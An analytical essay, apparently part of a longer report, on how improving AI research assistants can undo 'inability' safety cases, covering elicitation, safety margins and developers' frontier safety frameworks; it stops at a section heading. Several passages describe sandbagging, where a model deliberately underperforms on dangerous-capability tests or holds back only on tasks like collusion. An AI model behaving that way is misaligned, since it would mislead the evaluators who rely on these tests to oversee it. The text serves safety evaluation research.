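# Making AI research assistants more useful without losing the argument that they are too weak to be dangerous

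## What inability arguments claim and what makes a research assistant useful

An AI research assistant is a language model that does part of a scientist's or engineer's work, such as reading papers, writing and debugging code, running experiments and reporting the results. The companies that build the most capable models use them this way in their own research. Some of that work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

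The same companies have to explain why running such a model is acceptable. They have usually said that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever anyone does with it. But making the assistant better at its job may also make it more capable of causing one.

### Safety cases and four kinds of argument

Engineers call a formal justification of this sort a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to aviation, railways and self-driving cars. A developer must argue about outcomes, and listing the good practices it followed is not enough. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces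 them otherwise.

A safety case also has a scope, which becomes important once people start improving the system. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model. The case allows for one year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, plus some further training, measured against the computation used in the original training. Once the model has used up those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

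In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a safety case can use into four types, which they explain with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument fits a robber who is an infant and cannot walk, so the diamond would be safe on an open table. A control argument fits a robber who could steal the diamond but is in jail. A trustworthiness argument fits a robber who is free and able to take it, but so committed to obeying the law that he never would. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager's role is filled by an AI adviser whose judgement about other systems is at least as reliable as a human expert's.

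### What an inability argument has to establish

An inability argument claims that "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", where X is a specific harm (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). *Safety case template for frontier AI*, the source of this wording, uses cyberattack as the harm. The condition "even absent any safeguards" is demanding because the developer cannot rely on the model's trained refusals, monitoring or limits on who may use it. Clymer and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the model on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, or released for anyone to download and modify, and still unable to cause the harm.

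Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the arguments. The developer needs to know only what the model can do, not what it would choose to do or whether a guard would catch it. The same evidence can also cover more than one risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model too weak at hacking to be dangerous in skilled hands is probably also too weak to do harm by hacking on its own, even if its goals have gone wrong. The tests also already existed, and the *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, observes that anyone who uses ability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on such arguments, stated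 or unstated.

In the process Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) lists the ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the plans on the list. For the theft of another model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), one proxy is finding flaws in a login system when given the relevant information. Such tests are called dangerous-capability tests. The developer has to show that the model fails them even after training on the tasks. It also has to show that its models will keep failing for as long as the case is in force, "even as they learn or are modified". This is the hardest requirement to meet for a research assistant that is constantly being improved.

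A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability above which an inability argument no longer holds. Choosing a number for it takes judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, describes a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human virologists averaged 22.1% on it. OpenAI set one of its several warning lines for biological risk at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, and OpenAI got an upper estimate of 63.11% by counting the model's refusals as correct answers. It counted them this way because refusals are safeguards, and an inability argument, by definition, cannot rely on safeguards.

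Each type of harm has its own threshold, so a model can be over one and under another. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for what it calls AI self-improvement. The self-improvement level is an example of an AI research threshold, a limit set on a model's ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. So by the autumn of 2026, inability arguments at the frontier still held for some harms but no longer held for others, for which OpenAI now relies on safeguards.

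An inability argument can also fail before anyone has demonstrated the danger. In an early notice about its cyber results, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out critical capabilities. That is enough to end the argument, because the burden is on those making it to show that the model lacks those capabilities. The AI Security Institute expects inability arguments to weaken gradually, because as scores approach a threshold, it becomes less clear that the tests measure the right thing or that the threshold is in the right place. Confidence in the argument should fall accordingly.

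### What turns a model into a research assistant

On its own, a language model just answers questions. Most of what makes it useful in a laboratory comes from what people add to it, and testers add many of the same things to assess how dangerous a model is. Testers call this elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model by prompting, scaffolding, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Underelicitation occurs when an assessment fails to bring out what the model can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately did badly.

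Prompting requires the least effort of these methods. A researcher might ask the model to break a hypothesis into parts and propose a check for each before it designs any experiment.

Tools let the model do a task instead of only describing how someone else might do it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra gets a small, partly trained language model, a single high-end graphics processor, internet access, a store of datasets and five hours. Astra has to choose the data and training method and make the small model better at a set task.

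Scaffolding, also called a harness, is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and work with other copies of itself. In a research setting, it might record the outcome of every experiment and show the model that record before it picks the next one. People who work with these systems often care about the scaffold nearly as much as the model, because a model that has no record of a failed experiment can easily run it again.

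Good scaffolding makes long runs and teams of agents possible. OpenAI's clearest example comes from security research, where the same set-up made Astra productive and revealed how dangerous it was. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a standard coding harness, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, then asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections. Twelve hours later Astra had adapted the attack to the official release. This was one of the assessments behind the Critical rating, and *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as having the Critical ability "with the right tools and access".

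Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen data or tasks. A developer could record how its best researchers track down errors in experiments and train the assistant on the recordings. Testers also use fine-tuning to find out what a model cannot do. Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the gold standard for inability arguments, because a model that still fails after many worked examples probably cannot do the task, at least not by the demonstrated method. Training by reward alone gives weaker evidence of inability because it strengthens whatever already succeeds, and the model may never find the method that works.

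Sometimes a single test measures both usefulness and danger. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. The evaluation also includes six alignment auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour that researchers had found in real experiments, without hints about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%. A research manager would take that score as a sign of a very useful research assistant. OpenAI's safety staff also had to use it to judge how close the model was to the High threshold for self-improvement, and they concluded that it was still below it.

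### Why the preparation cannot wait for stronger models

Nobody in this literature expects inability arguments to last. Clymer and colleagues predict that developers will move through the four types in the order given above. They rate dangerous-capability tests as potentially strong evidence that scales poorly, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities being tested. Buhl and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced systems will need trustworthiness arguments instead. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for an AI that writes code for a robot. The case rests on the AI's inability to scheme, checks of its code and physical limits on the robot, and the paper anticipates removing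 the inability part from any future version.

Trustworthiness arguments are not yet ready to replace inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues think that, for advanced systems, they will probably require fundamental research advances. Good behaviour in tests does not prove that a model is trustworthy, because it might behave well only until it detects a real opportunity to misbehave. Buhl and colleagues add that developers will come to depend on these less tested arguments just when the systems are more dangerous.

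Current models could do much of the research needed to develop trustworthiness arguments, which is the idea behind automated alignment researchers. A developer that waited for a stronger model to do this research well would need a trustworthiness argument before it could safely use that model, and producing such an argument is the purpose of the research. A model still covered by an inability argument can be used without one. Its findings may be wrong, and people will have to check them, but if the inability argument is sound, the model cannot cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

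Developers already have models that they consider useful for research but rate below their thresholds for dangerous capability. The newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI regards GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, and OpenAI rated the model below High for self-improvement. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Claude models wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems but remained under its threshold for automated research. Anthropic was less sure than before that the models were under that threshold.

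An inability argument may not hold for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the system card for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, launched alongside it, did not.

It can also be hard to tell which system an inability argument covers. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not establish whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. The paper also raises what it calls a fundamental concern,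 that the developer would be working to add many of the abilities that could undermine the argument.

A developer that wants useful alignment research before its inability argument stops holding has reason to give the assistant better tools, scaffolding, longer runs and more training. Each of these can raise the assistant's abilities beyond what the developer assessed, so the argument may fail sooner, or fail without the developer noticing. Withholding them protects the argument but may leave the assistant too weak to produce the research in time.

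## How improving an assistant can undo the argument for its safety

A research team that builds a better harness for its assistant may undermine the safety case without realizing it, even though the model's weights haven't changed since the safety staff tested them last month. An inability argument has to cover every way someone could realistically run the model, and the research team may have found one that the testers missed.

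### The constraint on the developer

Let m be the model, and let e be the elicitation, meaning one combination of prompts, scaffolding, tools, computing budget and extra training. D(m, e) is the model's score on a test of one dangerous ability, such as hacking, when it runs with e. U(m, e) is its usefulness for research with the same e. T is the capability threshold for that ability.

A low score for the bare model does not satisfy an inability argument. The argument requires that

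D(m, e) < T for every e in E,

where E is the set of reachable setups. The developer wants to pick the working setup with the highest U(m, e), but can rely on the inability argument only while this condition holds. There is one such condition for each harm.

Much depends on what E includes. Clymer and colleagues ask that the model be too weak to be dangerous in "any realistic setting". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for testers in 2024 that count changes people could make to a model after its release or theft, as well as changes by the laboratory's own employees, so E includes the research team's harness. But E cannot include everything anyone might invent. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that no test team can do the work of the whole machine learning research community, and suggests testing against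 current conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve.

In practice, developers limit E by time and effort. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discusses Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The claim covered the next three months and allowed for modest improvements in scaffolding or tools. If the research team made a large improvement in the second month, the claim would no longer apply to the assistant, even if the assistant was still harmless.

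Testers can try only some of the setups in E, so their best score, D(m, a) for the assessed setup a, is a lower bound on what the model can do. The inability argument needs an upper bound. As Clymer and colleagues observe, a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it. A failed test might mean only that the testers used the wrong prompt. So the developer keeps a safety margin, T − D(m, a), and assumes that no reachable setup raises the score by more than that.

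A research team trying to raise U is searching E again, often with more people and time than the testers had. It may find dangerous ability without looking for it.

### Which assumption each improvement can break

Better scaffolding can invalidate the assumption that the testers' scaffold was about as good as any that others will build. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task, and ask only that the team be competitive with the people it stands in for. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising their prompts and scaffolding until the gains become small, and to follow public leaderboards for ideas. Some people who find improvements have reasons to keep quiet about them, as Goemans and colleagues also note, and inside an AI company those people may be the testers' own colleagues.

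Even a careful test can miss abilities that a research harness would add. METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. If an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, the failure is spurious, and the tester should fix the problem or count the run as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix. The tester makes a good-faith effort to remove it on practice tasks, and if it still occurs in the final test, it counts against the model's ability. One of METR's examples of a real failure is an agent on a long task that cannot fit everything it has learned into the text it can take in at once. A harness that logs every experiment and retrieves the relevant entries is meant to solve this problem. METR accepts that some real failures may come from scaffolding that would take a lot of work to improve. Testers might not do that work for one evaluation, but a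 research team that uses the assistant every day has good reason to.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models and concluded that a test score reflects both what the model can do and what the scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't say how they were elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration.

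New tools can break the assumption that the model was tested with every means of acting it will have at work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls these means affordances. Its examples include internet access and the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. A model's affordances partly determine how close it gets to the limit of its abilities. A model that can describe a network attack but has no command line will fail a test that asks it to carry one out. If researchers then give it a command line for running experiments, it may pass the same test without having learned anything new.

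Tools can also give a model abilities in combination that none of them gives alone. Web search lets a model find an attack program and a code interpreter lets it run one, so a model with both can find a program and then run it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) makes this point formally. It derives every goal an agent could reach with its abilities, and the derivation has to start over whenever someone adds a tool. Testers don't have to try each combination separately if they can give the model all the tools at once. But they can't include a tool that the research team hasn't built yet, and they may lack the access to company code and computing clusters that a working assistant gets.

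Long runs can break the assumption that testers kept going until more effort stopped improving the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets, condensed their working notes when these grew too long and let them resubmit answers. It still describes its results as a conservative lower bound, because it left out more elaborate methods, such as using a checker to guide the search for a solution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, says that enhancements after training help reasoning models much more, as these models can often turn extra computation into better performance. Reasoning models may therefore need a wider safety margin than older models did.

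Repeated attempts can also make a dangerous success more likely. If a single run has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task, and 100 runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure would probably be lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. The successful run is also of little use unless someone can recognise it. But a tester who reported the average of a few runs would describe this model as almost incapable.

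*The Capability Frontier* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ordinary benchmarks, which usually take one answer per question from one model and so miss performance that is already attainable. For the most advanced models, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends measuring the best an agent can do with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles. Testers may step in to deal with a broken server or a CAPTCHA.

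Agents that work together raise a separate problem, because one agent's failure does not show that a group would fail. The AI Security Institute's elicitation techniques include having copies of a model criticise each other's work. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers first assess what each part of an AI system could do alone, then what several parts could do by interacting. Researchers already use many agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure reported by Fortune (2026).

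Fine-tuning turns m into a modified model, m′. The testers examined m, but the researchers now use m′, so the old scores are only indirect evidence about m′. A model can also change through use if the developer keeps training it on its interactions. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot help make a biological weapon until it trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the missing steps.

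Testers try to anticipate this by fine-tuning the model themselves, assuming that nobody will later train it much better. Goemans and colleagues doubt that this assumption always holds, because a state with a secret collection of software flaws could train the model on better examples than the testers had. A developer's research team could have a similar advantage if it had recorded its best engineers at work for months.

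Human demonstrations may also be the wrong examples for a model to learn from. According to Redwood Research, AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to imitate the experts might check its score less often and do worse as a result. A fine-tuning test based on human demonstrations could then make the model look incapable, and later training by reward on research tasks could uncover a method that no human had demonstrated.

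### A worked example

All the scores in this example are invented. Suppose a hacking test runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60. The bare model scores 30. With the testers' own scaffolding and tools it scores 45, which leaves a safety margin of 15 points. The research team then makes three improvements, each on top of the one before.

| Working setup | Invented score | Compared with the assessed 45 | Compared with the threshold of 60 |
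|---|---|---|---|
| Research harness | 42 | 3 below | 18 below |
| Harness and fine-tuning | 50 | 5 above | 10 below |
| Harness, fine-tuning and a team of agents | 62 | 17 above | 2 above |

The harness adds 12 points to the bare model's score but doesn't affect the argument, because the testers had already got a higher score from the model. Testers can easily do better than a harness. In separate experiments, METR (2024) found that two open-source scaffolds got noticeably worse performance from the same model than METR's own very simple one. The team of agents also adds 12 points, but this takes the assistant above the level the testers assessed, so the argument no longer holds. The size of an improvement therefore means little unless the developer knows how the assistant compared with the assessed level beforehand.

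At 50, the assistant has exceeded the assessed level of 45, so the developer can no longer call that its maximum score. The inability argument still holds because the margin was meant to absorb such surprises, but a third of the margin is gone. The developer should also be less confident, since either the testers missed something or training has changed the model, and the next improvement could bring another surprise.

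At 60 the margin would be used up, and at 62 the inability argument would be false. A catastrophe could still be unlikely, because the developer may have chosen a cautious threshold, with serious danger starting only at perhaps 70. Monitoring and restricted access might also prevent the harm, although the developer would then be making a control argument. But if the test is a poor stand-in for real hacking, the assistant may already have been dangerous at 50.

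Crossing a threshold can create obligations before any harm occurs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An assistant that reached Critical because of its research setup would therefore need new safeguards even if OpenAI planned to use it only internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity as one reason to strengthen safeguards at all stages of training.

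If someone could already have done the fine-tuning and built the team of agents when the testers recorded the invented score of 45, the inability argument was wrong even then. The researchers only found a setup that the argument should have covered from the start.

The researchers might not notice that they had found it, because they are measuring U and see that experiments finish sooner and need fewer corrections. They would see the 62 only if someone reran the hacking test on the assistant as they now use it.

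### What stronger testing changes

If the testers had used elicitation at least as strong as the research team's, D(m, a) would be at least as high as D(m, w), where w is the working setup. That setup would then not weaken the argument, however useful it made the assistant. In the example, the research team can do whatever it likes as long as the hacking score stays at or below 45.

The comparison has to hold for the harm in question. A test scaffold built for short hacking puzzles might excel at those but still be weaker than a research harness on an attack that takes three days. The European Union's code of practice for developers has a similar rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the way the companies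 expect people to use the model.

Stronger testing also brings the measured score closer to the threshold. If the testers had used the same fine-tuning as the researchers, they would have measured 50, leaving a margin of 10. If they had also used the team of agents, they would have measured 62, which is above the threshold, and the developer would have had no inability argument.

Part of this cost is only apparent. Let b be the allowance that the developer makes for ability that the testers failed to bring out, plus ability that people will add later. The developer needs

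D(m, a) + b < T.

Better testing raises D(m, a) but leaves less undiscovered ability for b to cover. If the measured score rises by five points and b falls by five, the developer is no worse off. If b cannot fall by that much, the original allowance was too small, and the developer is better off knowing that it was.

A developer that depends on an inability argument to keep its assistant running has a reason not to test it very hard. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and the same pressure could make them stop improving their scaffold early.

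### How closely research ability and harm are linked

How much usefulness a developer can gain under the constraint depends on how much D rises with U, which differs from one harm to another.

For an AI research threshold, such as the one Anthropic defines in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress, research ability is itself the danger. U and D then measure nearly the same thing, and the constraint limits how good the assistant may become at its job. Restricting it to alignment research would not change this much, because the skills it uses to debug an alignment experiment would also speed up other AI research. Redwood Research points out that testers do have one advantage, since a model that hid its research ability in all its work would have to defeat the efforts of all the engineers trying to make it a better researcher.

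Many other harms are different activities from research but require some of the same general skills. For example, an assistant that can plan a long series of experiments, write the code and recover when something breaks has much of what it would need for a long cyberattack. This overlap is why Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous-capability tests as scaling poorly.

The developer then needs to know how much danger comes with each gain in usefulness. If every three points of usefulness added one point of danger, the 15-point margin in the example would leave room for almost 45 points of usefulness. If every point of usefulness added a point of danger, it would leave room for less than 15. The ratio probably differs between improvements. A harness that helps the assistant search the literature may add little to its hacking ability, while one that keeps it working through a two-day debugging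 session may add a lot.

Some harms also require knowledge that most research does not. An assistant might be excellent at experiments on language models but lack the practical knowledge needed to produce a pathogen. Making it a better planner would then raise D only until the missing knowledge became the obstacle. Clymer and colleagues describe unlearning, in which the developer erases dangerous knowledge from the model and keeps checking that it has not come back. They class it as a control argument, presumably because it works only while the developer keeps checking.

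The setup also affects how separable the knowledge is. An assistant with open web access may be able to look up what the developer erased, and one that keeps training on what it reads may relearn it. The developer could block the relevant pages, which might work well in practice. But the block would be a safeguard, so an inability argument could not rely on it.

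## First view: test the assistant above its working strength and keep a margin

The first of four views on what a developer should do is that stronger testing is enough. Its supporters can accept everything said so far about scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. They still hold that a developer can make an assistant more useful and argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, provided the developer always tests it above its working strength and keeps a margin.

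The view suits a research assistant better than a public product, because testers can ask in-house researchers for the harness they use. With a public product, testers have to guess what harness criminals will build.

### From a feared attack to a test score

Goemans and colleagues show what the full argument would look like for cyberattacks. They start with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims until a test or an expert can support each one. They also list "defeaters", which are specific ways a claim could be false.

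The developer begins with risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the worry is that the AI model would make this person as effective as an apprentice in the field. Developers should test at least the risk models that need the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

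This works only for known kinds of attack. The developer watches for new kinds after release, revises the safety case if one appears, and keeps a procedure ready for taking the model offline. That part of the template relies on monitoring, so it is not strictly an inability argument.

Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these, the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer needs to know how novices and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search to help. This baseline is uncertain because volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers.

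The developer then evaluates the model working alone, with some human oversight, or as a helper to human volunteers. Tests of the model working alone matter because a skilled attacker could build an agent around it that does better than the attacker would by chatting with it. Research teams routinely build such agents.

A low score supports the inability argument only if the testers did not underelicit the model. Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation into ordinary lack of rigour and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The rigour needed depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but if it is a state, the testers need state-of-the-art elicitation, with tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning as well as good prompts. Ideally they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement.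 They document what they tried, and an independent reviewer reads the report and transcripts of individual runs.

An assistant meant for a developer's own research team requires the state-of-the-art standard, because that team knows the model well and works on it every day.

Goemans and colleagues say the developer should allow for both secret improvements and attackers with better private data by setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that an unexpected gain in the real world still leaves the model short of dangerous ability. They don't say how conservative the threshold should be.

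Inside a single company, both problems should be smaller. The developer can require researchers to give the testers every new harness before using it, along with any recordings or datasets they plan to train on. The testers then have the same private data as the researchers, and improvements go undisclosed only if staff break the rule.

### How a failed test can become an upper limit

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the assistant can do, but a test gives only a lower bound. According to Redwood Research, testers try to get the upper bound by replacing everyone and everything that might produce a dangerous result with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in fails, the original should fail too.

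A red team stands in for people who might enhance the model. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so they stay competitive. Whether the substitution works depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with those of the people it stands in for.

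When the system being tested is a research assistant, the red team has to stand in for the research team. A dozen testers cannot do as much work as several hundred researchers, but they can start from what the researchers have built.

Testers also need to modify the model itself, because it might hold back in the test but not at work. They usually begin with a version trained to help with any request, which removes general habits such as a reluctance to write attack code. This version may still hold back on the few tests that matter most. For that problem, Redwood Research turns to fine-tuning on the dangerous ability itself. Testers train the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measure it on another. If the model was holding back on both, the training penalises it for doing so, and its score on the second set should rise to its real level.

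This can fail in mundane ways. Suppose the testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly put five in each set. If collusion with other AI systems ends up in the second set, and the model holds back only on collusion, training won't correct the underperformance. A model that can tell its own writing from a human's could also imitate human demonstrations faithfully during training, then underperform again when it writes for itself. Testers can counter this by splicing human passages into the model's output at irregular points, so that it cannot predict whose words come next. When testers train by reward, the model might avoid trying the strategies that would work. A person can then suggest a strategy and check that the model carries it out competently.

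Researchers can check whether fine-tuning works by building models that underperform on purpose, such as ones that show an ability only when given a password, and seeing if the training recovers the ability. Success across several different designs would be fairly good evidence, but a model that learned to hold back on its own might respond differently.

All of these bounds apply to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. A research assistant's deployment does change, so Redwood Research treats a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones, with a new test for each. The developer can then notice a dangerous gain in capability and respond, as long as the AI software stays secure on the developer's servers. An internal assistant meets this condition more easily than a model that anyone can download. But if someone steals the weights, the retesting does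 not cover what the thief does with them.

Redwood Research adds that the same ideas apply to getting safety research out of powerful AI agents. The testing the first view requires can therefore help the research too, because researchers can adopt any better way the testers find to get work out of the model.

### A procedure for a research team

A developer could make this a working rule by listing the changes that require a new test and having the testers run the changed assistant on dangerous tasks before the researchers adopt it. The list might look like this.

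| Change the researchers want to make | What the testers do first |
|---|---|
| A new or rewritten harness | Adapt it to the dangerous tasks and run the full set |
| A new tool or access to new data | Test with this and all existing tools switched on together |
| Longer runs or more agents | Repeat the tests with at least the same budget |
| Memory that lasts between runs | Test a copy that has the assistant's accumulated notes |
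| Fine-tuning, however small | Treat the result as a new model and fine-tune it further on dangerous tasks |

Adapting the harness, as the first row requires, takes a good deal of work. A harness that tells the model to form hypotheses and plot results may do poorly at hacking only because its instructions are written for research. The testers have to replace those instructions with ones suited to an attack, add the tools an attacker would want, and keep whatever made the harness good, such as its record of failed attempts. Otherwise, they may wrongly conclude that a powerful harness adds no danger.

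A safety margin is necessary even if every change on the list leads to a test, because the list will leave out some changes. For example, researchers get better at prompting, and small fixes to the harness accumulate. Testers also make mistakes.

In the notation used earlier, the developer needs D(m, a) + b < T, where D(m, a) is the score in the assessed setup, T is the threshold and b is the allowance. The allowance can be split in two:

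b = u + g × t

Here u covers ability that the testers missed, g is a pessimistic estimate of how many points the assistant could gain in a month through changes that don't trigger a test, and t is the number of months until the next test. Rearranging gives the longest the developer can wait:

t < (T − D(m, a) − u) / g

In the earlier invented hacking test, the threshold is 60 and the assessed score is 45. If u is 5 points and g is 2 points a month, the next test must come within five months. If a new harness raises the assessed score to 50, the permitted wait falls to two and a half months. At 54 it is two weeks, and at 55 no wait is permitted, although the assistant is still five points below the threshold. The tests therefore have to become more frequent as the assistant improves. In practice, the argument no longer holds when the permitted wait is shorter than the time a good test takes.

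The estimate of g needs to be pessimistic because gains are uneven. Suppose the last six months brought gains of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 points. The average is a little over 3, but a developer that had allowed 3 points for each month would have been 6 points short in the last one. Past gains are a sensible starting point, but six months of data can't show how large the rare jumps get. The value of u is even harder to estimate. One way is to check how much more people eventually got out of old models than the first testers did.

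Goemans and colleagues build their caution into the threshold, whereas this calculation includes it in the allowance. The arithmetic is the same either way. But a developer should be careful not to use a cautious threshold to justify a smaller allowance and later use the allowance to justify raising the threshold.

### What companies have committed to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes close to this view. It directs testers to use the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also directs them to match their methods to the access attackers will have. For example, they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. By the same reasoning, they should also fine-tune any model that OpenAI's own researchers will fine-tune. Because scaffolding keeps improving, OpenAI regards any single elicitation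 as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts that tests give lower bounds, but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The margin is supposed to reconcile these positions. The developer adds an allowance to the lower bound and argues that the model's real ability is below the total. OpenAI's framework commits the company to taking the uncertainty into account, but gives no size for the allowance or method for calculating it.

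OpenAI's rules on retesting apply to research assistants. They cover agents that the company uses only internally, if these substantially advance the frontier of capability. They also cover significant changes to how people can use an existing model, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A research team could make five improvements worth three points each, and perhaps none would count as a substantial advance. A footnote adds that fine-tuned versions of a model rated below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. The first view would presume the opposite for an assistant that researchers fine-tune to make it more capable.

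OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, repeats the rule about lower bounds and gives an example of a margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model would no longer hold, which is close to a list of triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. The framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight.

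OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the early notice about Astra's cyber results, applied this rule on August 7. From then on the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that further tests had confirmed the rating. The caution was justified in this case, and it gave the company more than three weeks of monitoring that it would have missed by waiting for proof.

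Anthropic has found it hard to put a number on a margin. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An earlier version was more exact and included a buffer for sixfold scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under that earlier version and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently make such predictions anyway. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, but Anthropic judged the risk of serious underelicitation to be low.

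In the same review, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not rush their elicitation. That is reasonable, but in the formula above, doubling t doubles the allowance for gains between tests. The change is worthwhile only if better elicitation reduces u by at least as much as that allowance grows.

By February 2026, when it replaced the policy, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its AI research threshold, and said that this required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an additional precaution. A company that treated the threshold as crossed whenever there was serious doubt might have decided differently.

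Written commitments across the industry are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, with totals ranging from 8% to 34% and a median of 18%. The study argues that thresholds should include safety margins, and that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even when the model has not changed. But many of the commitments it examined contain phrases such as "as appropriate", which let the company decide case by case. Low scores do not prove that companies test badly, since some may do more than they promise, but they do mean that outsiders often cannot tell how well a company tests.

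In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which contains the best-known of these rules, to cover training as well as deployment. It said it already required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### If the researchers have the bigger budget

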